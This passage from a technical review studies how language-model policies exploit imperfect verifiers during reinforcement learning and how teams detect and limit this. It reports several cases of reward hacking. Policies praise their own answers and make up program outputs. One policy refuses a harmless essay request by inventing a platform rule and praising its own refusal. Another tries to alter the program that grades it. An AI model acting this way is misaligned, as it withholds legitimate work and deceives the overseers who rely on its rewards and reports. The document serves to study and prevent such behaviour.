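The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in bad answers. Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when its odds ratio was higher. A feature that tends to appear in good answers becomes more frequent as the policy improves, so the policy collects the bonus more often and learns from it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule,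 but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

Once hacking began, most features spread quickly, but the format spread slowly, apparently because it was hard to produce. When the researchers prompted the untrained policy for it directly, the policy produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Hacking also made the policies less capable. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without a bias and 36.1% after learning to praise itself. In some runs, the damage barely showed in scores on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares two answers. In the instruction-following runs, the self-praising policy even scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the model it started from.

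Wang and colleagues then built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. The agent could see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, measured how common it was and estimated when it began. Its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for the best general-purpose coding agent. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, because a single self-congratulatory answer looks harmless unless one can see that all the others have become like it.

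The comparison covered only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run also contained only one planted bias. A real judge may have many overlapping biases, which would be harder to separate.

### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. It scored answers to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores. Some learned to give a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then learned to predict its scores through reinforcement learning.

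Policies trained with the direct judges followed the familiar pattern of eventually earning nearly perfect scores from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising too, which would normally suggest that the policy had improved.

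The researchers then read the answers. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, one policy refused and claimed that the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal as correct and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected followed this strategy. The policy had learned a strategy that fooled the gold judge as well as the judge it was trained against, so comparing the two judges' scores no longer revealed the problem. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this pattern didn't help.

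The deception also worked on a public benchmark, the creative writing section of Arena-Hard. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies trained from two other base models scored lower. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so a panel of models from several developers might be harder to fool, though in this case reading a few answers was enough to detect the deception.

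Liu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter direct judge rubrics that the gold judge had written for each request, but the policy still hacked it. The rubrics had raised the judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, slightly above the 89.3 of the best reasoning judge.

These results seem to conflict with those of Raychev and colleagues, whose direct judges usually trained models to write better stories than their reasoning judges did. But their gold model also scored directly, while Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned first. In both studies, the judges that worked most like the gold model were more successful, which may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation, since reasoning judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning led to hacking, as the direct judges did. Neither study shows which kind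 of judge would train the better policy by human standards.

### Grading proofs

Proofs are a more promising case for learned judges. Finding a mistake in a long proof is hard, but checking whether a reported mistake is real is much easier. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that DeepSeek built around that difference.

A model attempted 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of its attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small gaps scores 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. A grader then learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score. If it predicts $s'$ and the mathematicians gave $s$, its reward is $1-|s'-s|$, provided that it follows the required format.

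This reward has a loophole, because a grader can give a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported mistakes exist and justify the score. It learned from mathematicians' ratings of the grader's reports. The grader's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\times(1-|s'-s|)\times R_{\text{meta}},$$

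where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the report. A correct score with a made-up mistake now earns nothing if the meta-verifier notices. The average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, however, and the grader had trained to please it.

The policy learned to assess its own work too. It writes a proof and then a report on that proof in the grader's format. The proof counts for 76% of the reward and the report for 24%. To earn the report's share, the policy must predict the grader's score and give reasons that the meta-verifier accepts:

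| Grader's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward, if its reasons are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The policy therefore gets no reward if it praises its own bad proof, and about a quarter of the full reward if it reports the mistake. Before this training, it tended to label its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws.

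As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples. The researchers automated the labelling by having the grader examine each new proof many times. If enough reports gave the lowest score and the meta-verifier confirmed the mistakes they described, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no mistakes, the proof received a score of 1. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this method replaced human labelling completely.

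DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these results, so a policy that had only learned to fool the grader used in training would have done badly. The system used a lot of computation at test time, starting with 64 proofs per problem, checking each one 64 times and spending up to 16 rounds improving the best. The results show that the whole system works, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed.

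*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter grader that also trained on a meta-verifier's ratings. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if every check passes. Suppose a single check misses a certain mistake 60% of the time and wrongly rejects a good proof 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, the mistake gets past all eight only 1.7% of the time, but just 66% of good proofs pass. The eight checks come from one model and probably miss some of the same mistakes, so more would get through in practice. The grader still reached an F1 score of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting.

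*LeanPRM*, which trains a verifier on individual proof steps, closes a different loophole. In a proof with nine correct steps and one wrong one, a verifier that approves every step is right on 90% of the steps. The step reward for flawed proofs is therefore the share of correct steps the verifier approves multiplied by the share of wrong steps it rejects, so approving every step earns zero.

Automatic grading can still be too generous. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused DeepSeek's method of generating, checking and improving proofs, and also tested a language model as a grader on difficult olympiad-style problems. The average of 64 gradings gave DeepSeekMath-V2 a score of 73.8, which was 11.9 points above the human rating. A different scoring rule gave 57.7, which was 4.2 points below the human rating. A later project with Nemotron models, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), still credits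 five people with helping to grade its proofs.

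## How much verifier error training can tolerate

Every verifier makes mistakes, so a team usually has to decide whether to train with one that it knows is imperfect. If a test shows that a judge rewards 20% of wrong answers, the team also needs to know how often the judge rewards right answers and whether the policy can learn to cause the mistakes.

### How much signal random errors leave

The true-positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall, the share of right answers that a verifier rewards. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. The difference between them is Youden's index:

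$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. J is 0 if the verifier rewards right and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it rewards wrong answers more often.

Random errors weaken the training signal by exactly this factor. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the verifier's errors depend on nothing else, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,c.$$

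If a share $a$ of the policy's answers is right, the average reward is $\mathrm{FPR} + J\,a$. Training compares each answer with that average, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r] = J\,(c - a).$$

The false-positive rate cancels out because it raises every answer's expected reward equally. The noisy verifier therefore gives the same signal as a perfect one, $c - a$, multiplied by $J$.

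If a judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20% grades 1,000 answers, of which 10% are right, it rewards 95 of the 100 right answers and 180 of the 900 wrong ones. Almost two-thirds of the rewards then go to wrong answers, but training still favors right answers because J (TPR minus FPR) is positive, at 0.75. The average reward is 0.275. Right answers average 0.95, which is 0.675 above that, and wrong answers average 0.20, which is 0.075 below. With a perfect judge, the differences would be 0.9 and 0.1.

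GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the false positives raise that from 0.30 to 0.45. The gap between right and wrong answers therefore shrinks to about half of what it would be with a perfect judge in a large group, and to about 64% in groups of eight.

All of this assumes that the errors average out. A group of eight wrong answers should leave the policy unchanged, but this judge rewards at least one answer in 83% of such groups. If it rewards wrong answers at random, no kind of wrong answer benefits more than another, and the unwanted updates cancel over many groups.

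### J above, at and below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict how a whole training run will go. They divide the answers to a prompt into right and wrong ones and follow the share $p$ that is wrong. In its simplest form, their equation for GRPO is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common.

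To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives the average of five runs at each setting:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
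| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results match the predicted directions. The policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was −0.1, where the verifier was only slightly worse than chance.

The theory also predicts that noise slows learning without lowering the final accuracy. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. The prediction also fails in theory if training includes a KL penalty. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J moves that point closer to the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes an experiment with a KL penalty and a fixed training budget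 in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That experiment also left out clipping, GRPO's usual cap on how far one update can change a token's probability, and this may explain part of the drop.

At a J of 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives. The $\sigma$ in Rad and colleagues' equation explains this difference better than the results they connect it to, on how fast errors disappear late in training. Those results favour a verifier with no false negatives, which is the opposite of what they measured. When the policy is usually wrong, a verifier whose only errors are rejecting right answers gives out few rewards, so the rewards' standard deviation, $\sigma$, is small and dividing by it strengthens the signal. At the policy's starting accuracy, the formula gives a signal 2.3 times as strong with only false negatives as with only false positives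 (about 1.25 times in groups of eight, the size they used). Above 50% accuracy the order reverses. False positives may therefore harm training less than false negatives when the policy already solves most of its problems, as long as the errors are random.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A verifier's error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else in the question or answer, such as a format or a keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' study that accepted "Thought Process:" as an answer had an exploitable error.

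Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds under controlled conditions. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check the answer perfectly, and added one type of error to the program in each run. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which got 20.6% of the sums right before training, ended as follows:

| Error added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
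|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Refuses half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Refuses answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Rewards any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Rewards any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Rewards any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors did little damage here, but they sometimes did more. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model reached 80.0% instead of 93.5% when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

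The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy learned to use them differently. It put "Certainly" at the front of an ordinary solution. Once every answer contained the word, all the answers earned the same reward and learning stopped. With "python", the policy wrote code it couldn't run and then made up the output. Training reinforced this until the policy had almost stopped solving the sums.

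To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that answers containing a phrase would have under a perfect checker. A positive value means that the phrase tends to appear in better answers. They trained the OLMo model with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers before training | Average true advantage | Accuracy after training |
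|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Training suffers most when the verifier mistakenly rewards a phrase that is common in bad answers. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy kept repeating the instructions and never answered. Rarer phrases from bad answers faded as the policy improved. Phrases from good answers spread along with correct reasoning, then stopped further progress. This pattern is a useful guide, but single words followed it less consistently, and all 51 phrases came from one task.

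J measured before training would have been too optimistic about one run and too pessimistic about others. Few answers contained "python" at first, so the checker made few mistakes and J was close to 1, yet the run collapsed. When the checker instead rejected every answer in English, J began near 0. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can learn to avoid a systematic false negative, and once it does, the rewards become accurate.

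Training can get worse even when the checker makes fewer errors. A checker that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it did worse. This is probably because the one-sided reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

The effect of a verifier error also depends on the policy being trained. A Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the flaw had no effect on it. But rewarding near misses made this model worse at most of the tolerances tested, while it only held back the untuned models.

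When the verifier rewarded the trigger only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, even when the trigger word was "python". This is probably because solving the problem still gave a reward of 1, while the trigger gave 0.5 on average. When the verifier rewarded the trigger 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't collapse completely.

### Tests that let wrong programs through

Some systematic errors give a policy nothing general to learn. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems with about three tests each. With so few tests, some wrong programs pass, and the same ones pass every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 problems with these tests as the verifier, and separately with a different set of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang ran each version five times for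 400 steps and used the larger test sets to grade both on held-out problems.

The thin tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did no measurable harm to held-out accuracy. The policies trained with the larger test sets finished 0.20 points ahead, and the true gap is below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The gains from training were only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of them.

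An audit of all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the larger test sets found that 48% were actually wrong. Many of the others failed because the additional tests were faulty. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Training had no shared trick to reinforce, and the share of false positives stayed flat. It also didn't grow over 800 steps in a follow-up with two other small models. A larger policy might still find a trick that these models missed.

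Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and counted how many passed the thin tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the false rewards came from 18 problems, so a team could remove many errors by repairing a few test sets.

### Why two studies of noise disagree

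Two 2026 papers state opposite conclusions in their titles. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP and, with a chosen probability, reversed every test result for a group of answers. They redrew the errors each time a problem came up. Policies trained with a probability of up to 20% finished within one point of a policy trained without noise. At 30% they finished about two points behind, and at 40% the gap was substantial.

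The formula for J helps explain this tolerance. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $q$, the average signal is the original multiplied by $1-2q$, which equals J. At 30% noise, J is 0.4, so the policy still learns in the right direction on average. But the title claims more than the measurements support. There were only 90 validation problems, and at 20% noise the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The paper doesn't claim a general threshold.

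The harm from random errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups of answers or individual ones. With 10% noise, reversing the verdicts on whole groups lowered the best score by 0.9 points, while reversing them on individual answers lowered it by 3.6 points, although J was 0.8 in both cases. Individual errors scramble the ranking within a group, and GRPO learns from that ranking. Only two runs tested individual errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

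Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, kept the checker unchanged but replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones. They took the wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes, then trained the same model to match them. When every reference was wrong, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 9.0 points lower than with correct references. Rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box gave about the same accuracy as training it on all-wrong references. When 10% of the references were wrong, accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average across benchmarks.

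Earlier researchers had used this kind of data and reported much smaller losses. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong references in the earlier dataset and found that eight were right. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the references before running their own experiments.

The two papers' results are compatible because random flips and wrong references affect training differently. A random flip may reward a wrong answer once, but the reward is usually correct the next time the problem comes up. A wrong reference rewards the same wrong answer every time and never rewards the right one, so J is negative on that problem even if its average over the dataset is well above zero. The model already tended to give these wrong answers, and training reinforced that tendency. Gradient corrections designed for random noise didn't recover the lost performance.

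Wrong references are common enough to matter. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Correcting references is therefore worthwhile even if the checker is excellent.

### How accurate a judge has to be

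Benchmarks for judges usually report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy for judges that compare an answer with a reference. They collected questions from 41 sources and answers from 22 models, and at least two people checked each answer. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

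Because exactly half the answers are right, accuracy translates directly into J:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR} + (1 - \mathrm{FPR})}{2} = \frac{1+J}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 81% therefore means a J of 0.62, and 92% means 0.84. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, and training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In the benchmark, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored 81.1% and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 92.0%.

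These thresholds are much stricter than the theory of random errors suggests. Policies in Rad and colleagues' experiments still improved at a J of 0.3, which would be an accuracy of 65% on this benchmark. A judge with a J of 0.62 shouldn't make a policy worse if its errors are random, so the policies probably learned to exploit some of the judge's errors.

The thresholds don't apply to rule-based checkers, whose errors are mostly false negatives. Math-Verify scored only 67% on the benchmark. Its recall was 47% on the science questions used by Huang and colleagues, so J was at most 0.47, but training with it still improved the policy.

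Passing 92% doesn't guarantee a good run either. Plesner and colleagues also trained policies with two Qwen3 models as judges. The judges had to predict whether a program would pass its tests, and on the benchmark by Yan and colleagues they are only two points apart:

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Policy's best score | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 0.704 | 0.652 |
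| Qwen3 30B | 94.0% | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Running the tests | not applicable | 0.900 | 0.884 |

The policy started at 0.487, so both judges helped. But with the smaller judge, the policy's true score soon began to fall while the judge's reward kept rising. There was only one run per judge, and predicting test results is a different task from comparing an answer with a reference. Still, a small difference in benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee a small difference in training results.

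Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. Of these answers, 709 are wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%. A judge can be accurate on typical answers but barely beat this baseline on disputed ones, which are where a policy seems most likely to find judging errors to exploit.

### Gains from random rewards

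Training for a while to see whether benchmark scores rise can also be a misleading test of a verifier, because scores have risen even with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Random rewards have a J of 0, so by the earlier argument they shouldn't favour right answers at all.

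Researchers disagree about the cause of these gains. The original explanation is that clipping strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics. A second group suspects that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards brought stable gains. A third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and attributes them to the strength of the model. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family.

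The memory explanation fits two other results. The gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse in the original experiment. But the studies used different prompts, models and clipping, so the dispute remains open.

Random reference answers also differ from random rewards. When Zhu and Kang gave the same Qwen model random whole numbers as references, its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level.

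A benchmark gain doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. A comparison run with random rewards, or with rewards for format alone, shows how much of the gain would have occurred without the verifier. The benchmark should also be newer than the model.

### Judging an error rate before training

Across the 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can trigger lead to stagnation or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger lower accuracy gradually or do limited damage. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results come from a single run. Other model families often behaved differently.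 In one experiment, a Qwen model lost about four points on MATH-500 with random flips on 40% of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

A team can start by estimating J on answers from the policy it will train. If people label 200 of these answers as right and 200 as wrong, an estimated J of 0.75 is accurate to within about 0.06. The answers have to come from that policy because a verifier may do worse on better-written mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Even if it accepted every right answer from the strong model, its J there can't have been higher than 0.17.

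If J is close to zero or negative, the verifier needs to be replaced or repaired, unless nearly all its errors are false negatives that the policy could easily learn to avoid. If J is well above zero, the next step is to read the wrong answers that earned reward. Ordinary mistakes that differ from problem to problem, like those in MBPP, suggest slower learning or a modest loss. If the same wrong answer keeps earning reward on one problem, that problem's reference or tests may be wrong.

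A phrase, format or empty reply that earns reward on many different problems is more dangerous, even if it is rare. The team can estimate how common it is and whether it tends to appear in good or bad answers, as Egashira and colleagues did with 16 answers to each of 576 questions. Rewarding it could cause a collapse if it tends to appear in bad answers, or stop progress early if it tends to appear in good ones. The team should fix the error in either case before training, because the policy will have millions of chances to find it.

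## Running the training and limiting reward hacking

Tests before training can't find every error in a learned verifier, because the policy will write answers that nobody thought to test. The team therefore has to keep checking the verifier during the run, and should decide in advance what would make them stop training. Some training methods also make hacking less likely, but each has a drawback and none replaces these checks.

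### Before the run

The team first measures both error rates on a few hundred hand-marked answers from the policy it is about to train. It then submits the blank and generic answers that have fooled other judges. It also tests whether self-praise raises the score, for example by adding a sentence to real wrong answers claiming that they meet every requirement, and comparing the scores with and without it.

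A preference model has no pass mark, so the useful comparison is between a blank answer's score and the average score of the policy's own answers to the same prompt. If the blank answer scores higher on 5% of prompts, training will favour blank answers on those prompts as soon as the policy produces one.

Handwritten tests will miss some weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that searched judges' output probabilities for tokens that win approval. The tokens it found raised false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper limit, since a policy may never write such tokens. More realistic additions fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time, and Qwen- and Gemma-based judges at most 23% of the time.

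If the policy first learns from another model's solutions, those need checking too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 1.2% of the example solutions contained hacking, yet two of the six models trained on them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

Finally, the team chooses an oracle. The oracle must pass the same tests, should play no part in the reward, and should preferably come from a different developer than the judge. The team also sets aside two groups of prompts, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for measuring that checkpoint's quality. The second group gives a fairer figure because the best of several noisy measurements is usually a little too high.

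### During the run

At each checkpoint, the policy answers the same 1,000 or so prompts, and both the training verifier and the oracle grade the answers. The team plots the two average grades on one chart. The verifier's ordinary errors can produce a gap between the lines, so a gap is not alarming by itself. For example, a verifier that rewards 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives an average reward of 35.5% to a policy that is right 30% of the time.

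The share of wrong answers that earn reward is a clearer signal, and the team can measure it directly because it has both grades for every answer. A rise in that share is worth investigating because it means either that the policy has learned to trigger the verifier's mistakes or that the policy's own mistakes have become harder to spot.

A policy can collapse within 50 steps. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a mixture of mathematics problems with a learned reward model as the only verifier. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from about 80% at step 100 to almost zero by step 150, while the average reward kept rising. A team that checked accuracy only every 100 steps would have seen a good result at one check and a ruined policy at the next. Checking every 25 steps is affordable, since 1,000 gradings at a cent each cost $10.

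Tracking answer length and KL divergence takes almost no compute, so the team can record both at every step. A sharp rise or fall in length is a warning sign. The share of unfinished answers is also worth recording.

KL measures how far the policy has moved but not whether it has improved. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the accuracy of model-written biographies against KL. With their own training method, the share of correct facts rose from 0.653 to 0.889 as KL grew. With a fixed reward model, KL grew without a comparable gain in accuracy. A sudden jump in KL therefore doesn't prove hacking, but it is a reason to run the oracle check early.

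Someone also has to read the model's answers. The 20 with the highest training scores are the best ones to check, because successful exploits score highly. Comparing them with answers from an early checkpoint makes new habits easier to spot. In rubric-based training, the self-internalisation gap and an auditing agent can also warn of reward hacking.

The checks should continue even if the first few find nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which the policy tried to alter the program that graded it. Its early attempts failed and became rarer, but later ones succeeded.

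### Choosing a checkpoint

The numbers below are invented. A team trains a policy with a judge that, before the run, rewarded 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. At each checkpoint, an oracle regrades 1,000 answers and someone reads the 20 with the highest training scores.

| Step (invented data) | Training reward | Right answers, by the oracle | Wrong answers rewarded | Average length (tokens) | KL (nats) | Self-praise in the top 20 |
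|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 30% | 10% | 410 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 45.7% | 42% | 10% | 440 | 3 | 0 |
| 200 | 52.5% | 50% | 10% | 470 | 5 | 0 |
| 300 | 57.5% | 55% | 12% | 490 | 7 | 1 |
| 400 | 65.0% | 56% | 27% | 610 | 12 | 6 |
| 500 | 76.0% | 53% | 55% | 790 | 21 | 14 |
| 600 | 90.0% | 41% | 87% | 980 | 38 | 20 |

The team should stop at step 400. Since step 300, the reward has risen by 7.5 points but accuracy by only one, and the share of wrong answers that the judge rewards has more than doubled. The last two rows show what would have happened if the run had continued. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have selected step 600, where the policy is slightly less accurate than at step 100.

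Step 400 has the highest accuracy, but with 1,000 answers each figure is uncertain by about three percentage points, so 55% and 56% are effectively tied. The team should keep step 300, where the answers are shorter and self-praise is rare, and then measure its accuracy on the second group of prompts.

To train further, the team can repair the judge and resume from step 300. The obvious repair is to add self-praising wrong answers to the judge's training data, much as Zhao and colleagues did with truncated solutions. Gupta and Joshi tested this kind of repair during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a judge on tokens known to fool it cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without the repair. But a new search found tokens that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so the team needs to repeat the tests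 after every repair.

### What to report

Studies of verifiers are hard to compare because many leave out details that affect the result. Gupta and Joshi propose that every study report the following:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name and version, how it extracts answers, which answers it can handle, whether it judges whole answers or parts, and its output limit. The grader used for the final evaluation, separately. |
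| Verifier errors | Both error rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. Whether the errors are random or systematic, with separate tests for false positives and false negatives. Results of attempts to fool a learned verifier, and the rate of invalid responses. |
| Training | The oracle reward next to the training reward. Both the final and the best checkpoint. Success in one attempt and in several. Variation between repeated runs. |
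| Evaluation | More than one model family. Comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format. Benchmarks newer than the model, and a test for contamination. Results by problem and by category. |
| Training without reference answers | How often the rewards are correct, as well as how often the substitute labels are. |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers, example solutions filtered by their true reward, and published verdicts and code. |

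The protocol also advises against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is, as a sign of a healthy run.

Measuring success over several attempts matters because a policy can become more consistent while solving fewer kinds of problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained without reference answers, in which single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose, but across three models 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% were newly learned.

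The difference between label accuracy and reward accuracy matters when a policy's most common answer replaces the reference answer. At the start of one such run, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward.

### Letting a rule limit the learned score

HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, uses a learned reward model to rank answers only within limits set by a rule. The rule first divides the answers to a prompt into accepted and rejected ones. Within each set, HERO rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If $s$ is the rescaled score, the rewards are

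$$\hat r_{\text{rejected}} = -\alpha + 2\alpha s, \qquad \hat r_{\text{accepted}} = 1-\beta+2\beta s.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. If the rule accepts one of four answers and the reward model scores the other three 5, 2 and −1, those three earn 0.05, 0 and −0.05. The accepted answer earns 0.95, even if the reward model gave it the lowest score of the four.

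Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on 2,000 problems that a rule could check easily. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 48.2 on easily checked benchmarks and 47.1 on hard-to-check ones:

| Reward | Easily checked benchmarks | Hard-to-check benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

The limits seem essential. Simply adding the two rewards together gave a score of 58.7 on the easily checked benchmarks with the best of three weightings, barely more than the rule alone. Most of HERO's benefit came from ranking the rejected answers, which gives the policy something to learn from when the rule rejects a whole group. A reward model ten times larger brought no clear improvement.

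HERO's gains were smaller in other settings. When the training problems were hard to check, it beat the better of the other two rewards by about two points, and an 8-billion-parameter policy from another family gained a similar amount on hard-to-check benchmarks. GPT-4o graded those benchmarks, so the scores may include some of its errors.

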